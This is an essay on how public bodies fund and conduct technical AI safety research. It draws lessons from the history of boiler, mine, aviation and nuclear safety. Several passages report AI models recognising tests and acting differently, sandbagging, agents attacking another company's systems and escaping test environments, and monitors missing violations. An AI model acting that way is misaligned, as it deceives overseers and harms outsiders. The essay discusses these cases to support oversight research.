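# How governance institutions support technical AI safety research

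## What does AI safety research need that companies and universities do not supply by themselves?

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. Most of it now concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and are known as developers. Governments have funded parts of this research for years. Since 2023, some have also run institutes that do it, and a few legislatures have passed laws requiring developers to do more of it.

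Technical AI safety research falls mostly into four areas. Alignment training shapes a model's behaviour during development. For instance, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they preferred. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A researcher might find the pattern of internal numbers that corresponds to a concept, suppress it, and record how the model's answers change. Evaluation uses structured tests to assess what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might set hacking tasks of increasing length and note the longest one the model finishes without help. Monitoring covers models in use, typically with a second model that reads the first model's logs and passes suspicious ones to a person.

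All of these technologies still need development. Even evaluation, which sounds the most routine, is difficult because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, according to laboratory studies that Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it.

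### Who does the work, and with what

AI developers do much of the AI safety research, on their own models. University groups and non-profits also do some. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents (models that act with little supervision) can complete.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body with over 100 technical staff. It tests frontier models before their public release, under voluntary agreements with developers. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

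The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates AI models on a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research.

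The EU AI Office, set up within the European Commission in 2024, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It is mainly a regulator, with legal powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

All these groups need roughly the same inputs but hold very unequal shares of them. An obvious one is access to models. A researcher who wants to look inside a model needs its weights, the internal numbers that training produces, and the leading developers keep theirs private. Universities can download open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, but these trail the frontier. The AISI researchers found that on hacking tasks, the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So academics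 can do serious work on models that are fairly recent, at least by this measure, but they cannot study failures that appear only in the newest systems.

Safety research needs computing because most experiments involve running or retraining a model many times with one thing changed. Money pays for both computing and staff, but qualified staff are scarce. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies (CNAS, 2025). Salaries are part of the reason, but they aren't always decisive. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing top technical people into government for less pay than the private sector offers.

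Researchers also need records of failures, which are hard to get. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. That September, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, the chair of a House of Commons committee was still asking the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Researchers who want to know how often agents escape their test environments, and how they do it, depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

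Safety research also needs people who want its results. A method for proving that a model is safe enough to release has few users if no customer, insurer or regulator asks for the proof.

### Why too little of it gets done

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow set out economists' standard argument for why markets underinvest in research. A firm that pays for a discovery captures only part of the benefit, because others can use the knowledge too. Knowledge is in this respect a public good, since one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to withhold from people who did not pay. Suppose a better monitoring method costs £10 million to develop and would save each of five developers £4 million. The method is worth developing because it would save £20 million in total, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose £6 million and help four rivals.

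Tests are a good example of this pattern because a good test works on any developer's model. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for benchmarks through an open call for proposals. The British and American institutes then used several of them to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A charity therefore bore the cost of work that benefited two governments and two companies.

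An AI developer that weighs only its own losses will spend less on preventing harm than the total damage would justify. When its agents break into another company's systems, for example, that company bears much of the damage. Developers are few enough that they could in principle share the cost of safety research, and they already have a joint body for safety work, the Frontier Model Forum. But cooperation would not correct the underspending, because developers would still not account for harm to everyone else.

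Another problem is information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows much more than the other. George Akerlof's 1970 example was used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Frontier models fit this description fairly well. Customers and ministers can't easily tell whether a developer has tested its model thoroughly or only written a reassuring document, so developers gain less from thorough testing than they should. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives the lack of a common standard for developers' own safety research as one of its reasons for creating the institute. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework."

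Voluntary disclosure narrows the gap only somewhat. The CNAS analysts expected the existing information-sharing commitments between US developers and the federal government to fall short as companies have more to lose from transparency. Developers also lack some knowledge that governments have. Only people with access to very sensitive knowledge can judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and the British government argued that it alone could run such evaluations. Developers would need the state for this work even if they had unlimited money.

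Developers themselves may not know how well their safety measures work. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but added that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain. More disclosure would not resolve that uncertainty, because the necessary experiments still have to be run.

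Secrecy makes the experiments hard to check. To replicate a study and see whether its result holds, a second team needs the same model or one very close to it. If a developer reports that a new training method cut deceptive answers by half but withholds the model, the training data and the code, outsiders cannot confirm the finding or tell whether it depended on a quirk of the set-up. The habit of checking was weak in any case. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* reports that, soon after the US institute's creation, a bipartisan group of congressional leaders complained to its parent agency of self-referential findings and a lack of rigorous critique in AI safety research.

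There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A detailed account of how a model failed a bioweapons test could help someone reproduce the failure. Public bodies face the same constraint, and the AI Security Institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods. CAISI's silence is harder to excuse on those grounds, since it used to publish reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* had described the centre's evaluations as consistently rigorous, and Congress began asking in August 2026 why the reports had stopped. Moving research from a company to a government therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check it.

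Solving one of these problems can make the other worse. A developer that publishes a safety method gives it to rivals, but if it keeps the method private, nobody else can test it. Subsidizing safety work on the condition that the recipient publishes it addresses both problems, which is one reason to expect public money to be useful even where private money is plentiful.

Universities avoid part of this problem because academics earn their reputations by publishing. They mainly lack the newest models, the computing power to retrain them, and the salaries to keep people who could do that work. Academics also advance their careers more by producing new ideas than by carefully repeating earlier work or maintaining test suites that other people rely on. Without funding set aside for it, such work tends to fall to whoever is conscientious enough to do it.

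### The case that developers will pay anyway

One objection is that developers have commercial reasons to fund safety themselves, and some of the most successful alignment work came from them. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments of 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This work needed no government subsidy, because customers want models that do what they ask. A company whose agents attack strangers also faces lawsuits and lost contracts.

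AI developers have most of the computing power and specialised staff, and they see new failures first. One view is therefore that the best safety research happens where the models are developed, and that public money spent elsewhere pays for slower work on older systems. Public funding might even do harm if a government institute hires people who would have achieved more inside a company.

Companies have a strong commercial reason to fund safety research that improves their products, so a government that paid developers to make their models more obliging would probably be wasting its money. They have much less reason to study rare and severe failures, which customers seldom encounter. And no company can independently check its own work. Developers seem to accept this to a degree. OpenAI, for example, has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is modest evidence,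 because a company may also prefer a friendly government tester to a stricter regulator.

### Supplying research and creating demand for it

Public help comes in two forms. Supply-side support makes research cheaper or possible by providing its inputs: grants, computing time, access to models, or scientists on the public payroll. Examples include AISI's more than £15 million in grants and its agreements to test unreleased models. Demand-side support imposes duties that make safety methods necessary. If a law forbids developers from releasing a model without evidence that its safeguards work, they must find or buy a way to produce that evidence, which creates customers for researchers who have one.

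Grants alone can produce good papers that no developer has a reason to adopt. Requiring companies to test for safety when no usable methods exist can produce mere compliance documents, because companies will submit some test whether or not it measures the danger. A few measures both impose duties on developers and support research. Mandatory incident reporting, for example, burdens developers but also creates the failure records that researchers lack.

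Britain has so far relied mainly on supplying safety research and has demanded little of developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's research but lists ten gaps around it, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and mandatory incident reporting. It notes that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company assess a model differently. The US government also demands little of developers. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and as of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

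### AISI's letter of November 2026

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave the most direct official statement of the present need in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, which addressed the growing use of AI models to build their successors. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

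This claim is about missing evidence and leaves open whether existing techniques will fail. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has an institutional interest in the importance of its subject. Still, its staff have tested more models than almost any other outside group, over 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the measurements behind the warning are specific. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported from the letter that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

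The letter's figures on oversight are more relevant to research, though they are second-hand, taken from ai-monitor's German summary. Some 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people read roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When AISI used the same model to check another model's conduct, Astra missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

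The most hopeful reply to the letter is that AI can speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, and it may well do so. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which its staff published alongside the letter, also says that AI progress could slow down as well as speed up. But automated safety research needs a reliable way to check the automated researcher. If extra information can make a monitor worse, as it apparently did in the last result above, then checking is itself one of the unsolved problems, and adding more agents won't by itself solve it. Outside scientists also start late because, according to ai-monitor's account of the letter, developers use their strongest models internally for months, partly to build the next generation, before any government tester sees them.

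## How did public bodies carry out safety research in older industries?

Governments were paying for safety research on private companies' machines almost two centuries before Britain founded its AI institute. The American cases of steamboat boilers, coal mines, wind shear near airports, and nuclear reactors are especially useful because the public bodies involved had very different powers. They help show what research can do on its own and when it needs inspectors as well. But historians tend to remember the programmes that mattered, so these cases are poor evidence of how often such research succeeds.

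### Steam boilers

Many American steamboats of the 1820s ran on high-pressure steam, and their boilers burst often enough to alarm Congress. In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future of an Explosion*, members had almost no information about engines or boilers, and the resolution died. That same year, Philadelphia mechanics, craftsmen and inventors founded the Franklin Institute to promote what they called the mechanic arts.

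The Franklin Institute formed a committee on boiler explosions in 1830, and the US Treasury agreed to pay for its experiments. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke described the funding as the federal government's first grant for technological research.

Engineers at the time disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought water touching red-hot iron broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. The inventor Jacob Perkins blamed overheated steam. He thought that when the water level fell, the steam above it grew far hotter than the water, and any water that splashed into it would flash into more steam at enormous pressure. Others thought pressure simply rose until the metal gave way. The disagreement mattered because the remedies differed; a better safety valve, for instance, would do little against a hydrogen explosion.

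The committee built a small boiler with glass windows to test the theories. Injecting water into overheated steam lowered the pressure, because the water cooled the steam. The experimenters found no sign that hot boiler metal turned water into explosive gas. They also burst boilers on purpose by raising the pressure gradually. These explosions were as violent as the accidents on the rivers, so a gradual rise in pressure was enough to explain a disaster.

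The researchers also tested safety devices, including the fusible plug, a piece of soft alloy meant to melt when a boiler overheats and let the steam out. They found that under pressure, the parts of the alloy that melted most easily oozed out early, leaving a plug that melted only at a much higher temperature. The plugs that boat owners had been relying on could therefore fail to melt when a boiler overheated.

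The Franklin Institute published the committee's first report to the Treasury in 1836, and the committee proposed a law to go with its findings. Congress passed a weaker law in 1838. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months, but the act required no pressure test and did not define a skilful engineer. Inspectors had no common standard, and they collected their fees from the owners.

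Under the Steamboat Act of 1852, federal inspectors began testing boilers with water at well above working pressure, and examining and licensing engineers. The act also introduced new safety devices and created a permanent inspection service (Bernhardt, 2008). Some of the new technology disappointed. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) is mainly about a patent safety guard that the Treasury introduced and working engineers resisted.

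*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of explosions, deaths and steamboat traffic, suggests that federal research, and the spread of its results, may have done more for boiler safety than regulation did. The usual lesson drawn from this history is that research achieved little until Congress backed it with enforceable law. The study does credit the 1852 law with a dramatic initial drop in explosions, but it finds no such effect for the 1838 law, and boilers had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning. That steady improvement could also have come from boilermakers learning on the job, and there is no way to observe how safety would have changed in the 1840s without the Franklin Institute's research.

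### Coal mines

An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than 360 miners in December 1907. Many people in mining still believed that coal dust could not explode without methane, the gas that seeps from coal seams. Miners even packed loose coal dust into boreholes on top of their explosive charges.

Congress authorised an investigation of mine explosions in 1908 and gave the work to the US Geological Survey. *The Explosibility of Coal Dust* (Rice, 1911) records that the Survey's testing station in Pittsburgh passed to the new Bureau of Mines on 1 July 1910. The station had been setting off dust explosions in a gallery above ground, but some people doubted that a short gallery behaved like a mine. The Bureau therefore looked for an abandoned mine where it could set off explosions, a search Rice describes in *Coal-Dust Explosion at Experimental Mine*. It found nothing suitable and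 opened a new mine at Bruceton, outside Pittsburgh.

The experiments there showed that dust alone could carry an explosion through a mine with no methane present. The Bureau then demonstrated this to the industry. According to *First National Mine Safety Demonstration*, nearly 1,200 mine operators, miners and others with an interest in mining travelled to Bruceton on 30 October 1911 to watch a dust explosion. This was a sensible use of a public laboratory, because a mine owner could dismiss a written bulletin more easily than an explosion he had seen.

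Two practical measures followed. The first was a list of "permissible" explosives. *The Use of Permissible Explosives* (Rutledge and Hall, 1912) identified the blown-out shot, in which a charge of black powder or dynamite shoots flame back out of its hole instead of breaking the coal, as one of the most common causes of disastrous explosions. Bureau engineers fired explosives into mixtures of gas and dust and published a list of products that had not set the mixture off. The second measure was rock dusting, which means spreading powdered stone through a mine so that it mixes with the coal dust and absorbs the heat of a flame. According to the CDC, the federal health agency that later took over much of this research, George Rice of the Bureau recommended rock dusting as early as 1911, drawing on British experiments, and the Bureau's own tests supported him. *Coal-Dust Explosion Tests in the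 Experimental Mine, 1913 to 1918 Inclusive* (Rice, Jones and colleagues, 1922) reports the second series of tests in 704 pages.

The Bureau could not make anyone use the results. Its founding law gave it no authority to inspect or supervise mines, a job that Congress left to the states. Federal inspectors gained the right to enter mines in 1941, but they still could not order an owner to fix anything. According to *U.S. Bureau of Mines* on ETHW, an engineering-history wiki, a 1952 act provided for annual inspections of underground coal mines, and a 1969 act provided for more frequent inspections that also covered surface mines.

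Even without enforcement, the research settled the scientific argument within a few years, gave careful owners safer explosives and a cheap way to suppress dust, and gave state lawmakers specific measures to require. But explosions continued to kill miners. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* covers six disasters of 1940, including one at Bartley, West Virginia, that killed 91 men. Its chapters on prevention deal with dust control and blasting, which the Bureau of Mines had been studying for thirty years.

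Mine owners delayed because rock dusting cost money every month and prevented an accident that most mines would never have. Giving the Bureau inspection powers in 1910 might not have saved the men at Bartley, since state inspectors already had powers and used them unevenly. The Bureau's weak powers may also have given owners less reason to keep its engineers out. Even so, four decades was a long time to wait for owners to voluntarily adopt a measure that worked.

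### Wind shear and the F-factor

In aviation, researchers and the regulator worked on the problem of wind shear at the same time. Wind shear is a change in wind speed or direction over a short distance. Its most dangerous source is the microburst, a column of cold air that falls out of a storm and spreads in all directions when it hits the ground. A landing aircraft that flies through one meets a headwind, then a downdraft, then a tailwind. The headwind lifts the aircraft, so the pilot may reduce power just before the downdraft and tailwind push it down.

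On 2 August 1985, Delta Air Lines Flight 191 flew into a microburst on its approach to Dallas-Fort Worth and crashed, killing 137 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. *Airborne Systems Technology Application to the Windshear Threat* (Arbuckle, Lewis and Hinton, 1996) counts at least 26 US airline accidents since 1964 in which wind shear was a cause, with over 500 deaths. In 1986 NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, agreed to find out whether an aircraft could detect wind shear ahead of it.

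The programme first needed a way to say how dangerous a given wind was. A change of 40 knots might be harmless over ten kilometres and fatal over one. Roland Bowles of NASA devised a single number, the F-factor, which measures how fast the wind is draining an aircraft's energy:

F = (dU/dt) / g − w / V

U is the wind speed along the flight path (positive for a tailwind), and dU/dt is the rate at which U changes at the moving aircraft. V is the aircraft's airspeed, w is the vertical speed of the air (positive when the air is rising), and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A growing tailwind and a downdraft both make F larger. European regulators use the same formula with the signs reversed.

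The formula comes from adding up an aircraft's energy. Proctor, Hinton and Bowles (2000), in *A Windshear Hazard Index*, start with height plus V²/2g, which is the height the aircraft could gain by trading away all its speed. This total changes at the rate

V × [(T − D)/W − F]

where T is thrust, D is drag and W is weight. The term (T − D)/W is the engines' spare thrust as a share of the aircraft's weight. If F is larger than the spare thrust at full power, the aircraft must lose height or speed, whatever the pilot does.

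Suppose an airliner is flying at 75 metres per second, and within one kilometre a headwind of 10 metres per second becomes a tailwind of 10. The air is also sinking at 5 metres per second. The aircraft covers the kilometre in about 13.3 seconds, so the wind changes by 20/13.3, or 1.5 metres per second, each second. Dividing by gravitational acceleration, 9.81, gives 0.15. The downdraft adds 5/75, or 0.07, so F is 0.22. A typical twin-engine jet has spare thrust of about 0.17 at full power. This is 0.05 too little, so over the kilometre the aircraft loses 50 metres of height or the equivalent in speed. If the engines stay at approach power, it loses the full 220 metres, which may be more height than it has when it is about to land. Honeywell Aerospace's *Radar Corner* (2019) gives a similar example, in which an aircraft that meets an F of 0.15 over one nautical mile loses 911 feet if the pilot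 makes no attempt to escape.

Warning systems that sense wind shear once the aircraft is in it have an alert threshold of F = 0.105. For systems that look ahead, according to Proctor et al., the FAA treats an average F above 0.1 over one kilometre as hazardous and requires an alert at 0.13. Averaging prevents false alarms from ordinary turbulence, which can briefly produce a high F. The level also had to be high enough that pilots would believe the warning. About half of a sample of 251 microbursts would not have reached 0.1, while Delta Flight 191 encountered values above 0.25.

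NASA could then use this scale to compare sensors. It fitted a Boeing 737 with radar, an infrared detector and, for the second year, a laser system called lidar. Researchers flew it into storms near Orlando and Denver in the summers of 1991 and 1992. *Design and Conduct of a Windshear Detection Flight Experiment* (Lewis, Yenni and colleagues, 1992) explains how they compared each sensor's prediction of the F-factor a few kilometres ahead with the true value, which instruments on the aircraft measured when the plane reached that point. The crew flew through more than 75 microbursts and strong gust fronts at 750 to 1,100 feet.

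The tests showed differences between the three sensors that a buyer could not have learned from sales brochures. The radar's predictions had a 92% correlation with the measured values, and some of its warnings came up to a minute ahead. Lidar performed acceptably in Denver's dry air but gave no alerts in rainy Orlando, partly because of a hardware fault. The infrared detector detected several microbursts, but nobody could find a direct relation between the temperature changes it measured and the danger.

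Simulator tests showed how much looking ahead mattered. The average height at which pilots recovered varied by only about 20 feet between different escape manoeuvres, but it changed by almost 300 feet when they started the manoeuvre five seconds earlier.

Before these results were available, the FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements* (1988) required airlines to train their pilots and to fit jets with warning systems by January 1991. The only certified systems at the time were reactive, which means they give a warning after the aircraft has entered the shear. Some commenters objected that the rule would lock airlines into inferior equipment and slow the development of radar. The agency replied that predictive systems were at least ten years away and that accidents had continued despite training.

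The objection had some merit, and the FAA made some concessions. Its *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements* (1990) let airlines satisfy the rule with predictive systems once these were certified, and allowed extensions to 1993, though some airlines got longer. FAA's *Petitions for Exemption; Summary of Petitions Received; Dispositions of Petitions Issued* (1994) shows that Continental was still asking for more time in 1994 to install predictive devices instead of reactive ones. That same year, Continental became the first airline to carry passengers with a wind-shear radar, well ahead of the agency's ten-year forecast.

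NASA also helped write the certification test. Its researchers simulated seven wind-shear events, and manufacturers had to show that their radars would detect the hazard in them. By June 1996 three companies were making certified radars and had taken more than 2,000 orders. The experiments led to products quickly because the manufacturers, the airlines and the regulator had attended the same workshops since 1987.

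Wind-shear accidents became much rarer. In *Wind-Shear System Cost Benefit Analysis Update*, Hallowell, Cho and colleagues (2009) counted 13 such accidents to large airlines in the US from 1975 to 1985, with 400 deaths. From 1995 to 2007 they counted two, with no deaths, although there were many more flights. The accident rate per million take-offs and landings fell by 91%.

NASA's radar doesn't account for all of the improvement, because airports installed powerful ground radars in the same years and pilots learned to recognise the danger. The 1988 rule required commuter and charter operators to train pilots but not to buy warning equipment, and the same study found that their accident rate fell by 89%. The comparison is rough, with 19 accidents in the earlier period and five in the later one, but it suggests that training and ground radar accounted for much of the improvement. The onboard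 radar would probably have helped in the worst cases. In 1994 a USAir jet crashed at Charlotte, killing 37 people, after its reactive system gave no warning. In NASA's computer simulation of the storm, radar detected it more than 30 seconds before the aircraft would have entered it.

### Reports from pilots

Flight tests can only examine dangers that somebody has noticed. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

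The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting scheme of its own. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which still operates. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of something that went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it, sometimes telephone the sender for details, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and put the anonymous accounts in a public database.

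The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish people, except for crimes and accidents, which the scheme doesn't cover. If the agency learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. This gives pilots a reason to report honest mistakes.

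NASA's aviation safety reporting system depends on separating the body that collects reports from the one that can punish people. NASA knows enough about flying to understand the reports but has no power over anyone's licence. In AI, the same body may do both. In the EU, for example, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can also fine them.

Voluntary reports can reveal that a problem exists, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is. Some people report far more readily than others, and a campaign about one hazard can double the number of reports without any change in the hazard. Pilots used voluntary reports to tell NASA about wind shear, among other hazards.

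### Nuclear reactors

Wind shear had killed hundreds of people before anyone built a detector. Nuclear regulators had to assess accidents that had not happened yet, and their own agency was also supposed to promote the industry.

A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested this on a small model with an electrically heated core, and most of the emergency water escaped through the break before reaching the core. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had been licensing reactors on the assumption that such systems worked.

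The AEC issued interim cooling standards in 1971. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged them, and the public hearings that followed lasted until July 1973. Under cross-examination, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories admitted doubts about the computer models behind the standards. Their superiors had known of some of these doubts but not made them public. The AEC adopted stricter rules at the end of 1973, including a limit of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) on the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel.

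Congress then broke up the agency through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act made a new energy agency responsible for promoting nuclear power and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for regulating it, and it required the NRC to have a research office. The office gave the NRC its own scientists and research budget, so the NRC could check manufacturers' calculations by experiment.

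The most ambitious of these experiments took place at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, a small working reactor in Idaho where engineers deliberately caused coolant accidents, starting in 1978. The emergency water did reach the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. In 1988 the NRC changed its rule to let companies use more realistic calculations if they accounted for the uncertainty. Independent research can therefore lead a regulator to loosen its rules as well as tighten them.

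The AEC had meanwhile commissioned a study of how likely a serious accident was. Officials had wanted such an estimate since the 1950s, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Before the study, designers had picked a set of severe accidents and shown that the plant could withstand them, without estimating how often those accidents or worse ones might occur. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, directed the study, which the NRC published in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. It was the first full use of probabilistic risk assessment, which the NRC describes as a way of asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

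Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree runs backwards from one failure, such as a pump that stops, to all its possible causes, including a loss of electricity, a stuck valve, or an operator switching the pump off. The analyst estimates the small probabilities of the individual causes from maintenance records and combines them. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency pumps fail once in 100 attempts, both will happen about once in 100,000 years.

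Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and often they aren't. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to cables. The fire disabled many safety systems that an analyst might have treated as independent.

WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, and critics attacked both the figures and the tone. In 1977 the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review, which was delivered the following September (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of a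 summary that ignored the uncertainty. They could not tell whether the estimated risks were too high or too low, but they were confident that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

The nuclear industry's research institute, EPRI, disputed part of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the figures were probably too pessimistic, and could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most. EPRI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it agreed with the committee on most of the technical issues.

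The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff to use the method with caution. One senior official recalled that this had "a chilling effect". Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had named small leaks and operator error as important contributors to risk when most attention went to large pipe breaks. The method recovered its reputation, and the NRC now uses it throughout its regulation.

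This was a fair reassessment of the method. The accident supported WASH-1400's ranking of dangers, but it could not confirm the probability estimate, because WASH-1400 had examined two reactors of other designs and a single accident is compatible with many different probabilities.

The NRC also had a more direct warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators made the same mistake with the cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers who studied the incident wrote memos about it, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. In 1978 Congress's auditors criticised the NRC for having no systematic way to learn from operating experience. The NRC had a large research budget, but by the time of the accident it still had no such system, though aviation had set one up four years earlier.

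### The conditions that recur, and how AI differs

In all four cases, the researchers could cause the failure themselves or seek out the hazard. The Franklin Institute burst boilers, the Bureau of Mines dug a mine for test explosions, NASA flew into storms, and engineers in Idaho drained a reactor. They did not need a company's permission for the basic experiments. AI institutes need permission to experiment on the newest models because no government has yet trained a frontier model of its own.

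The results also became part of official checks. Inspectors applied the pressure test after 1852, and a certification exam included the F-factor. The Bureau of Mines had excellent results but no such checks in which to use them. It is probably the closest precedent for the UK's AI Security Institute, which also works by consent. The split of the AEC is a warning for the American centre, whose parent department is responsible for promoting American business.

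Public bodies worked with industry while remaining independent of it. Rockwell Collins modified the radar that NASA flew, and airlines helped to draft the certification rules. But NASA did the measurement itself, using its own instruments to judge whether a company's sensor had worked.

Bowles used the physics of falling air to derive the F-factor, which applied to every aircraft and every storm. AI safety researchers don't yet have a comparable theory for models, so it is harder to turn a score on a hacking or deception test into a threshold for withholding release. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, a problem that researchers measuring microbursts did not have. WASH-1400's problem with independent failures is likely to be worse in AI as well. If a developer uses one model to monitor another and both were trained similarly, they may share blind spots, and multiplying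 their error rates would then underestimate the chance that both fail.

Publishing safety research was also simpler in the older industries, because nobody could use a bulletin on coal dust to attack a mine remotely.

AI may differ most from these older industries in how quickly it changes. Sixteen years passed between the Franklin Institute's report and the 1852 act, and more than forty between the first advice on rock dusting and regular federal inspections with some enforcement power. The wind-shear programme was faster but still took eight years to get from the first agreement to a radar on a passenger flight. Frontier models go through several generations in that time, and a finding about one may not hold for the next.

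AI researchers have a large advantage in how quickly they can repeat tests. NASA spent two summers chasing storms to collect about 75 encounters, while a team with access to a model can run a test thousands of times in a day, changing one detail each time.

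## When have legal requirements brought new safety methods into being?

When the FAA ordered airlines to install wind-shear warning systems in 1988, they could already buy a certified one. Legislators sometimes go further and set a standard that no existing technology can meet, so that industry has to develop one that does. Economists call this technology forcing. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes it as a way to make companies bear the costs that their products impose on other people. AI developers also have too little reason to pay for preventing harm to outsiders, so technology forcing is an obvious strategy to consider for them.

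### How technology forcing works

The law first requires a result and leaves the method open. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, probably the best-known example, limited exhaust emissions from cars without naming a device, so carmakers could invent one or license somebody else's, as Equitable Growth (2016) points out. With a deadline, companies then know when they will need the method. Suppliers also know when they will have customers, which matters because they often invent the method.

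The penalty has to be large, and companies have to believe in it. Let R be the cost of researching a new safety device, p the chance that the research succeeds, C the cost of fitting the device, F the penalty for missing the standard, and q the chance that the government really imposes it. The research is worth paying for when

p × (qF − C) > R

Suppose the research costs $100 million and has an even chance of success, fitting the device costs $50 million, and the penalty is $1 billion. If the penalty is certain, the expected saving from the research is 0.5 × (1,000 − 50), or $475 million, which exceeds its cost, so the company should do it. If the company expects only a one-in-five chance of paying the penalty, the saving falls to 0.5 × (200 − 50), or $75 million. This is less than the research costs, and the company would do better to spend its money lobbying for a delay.

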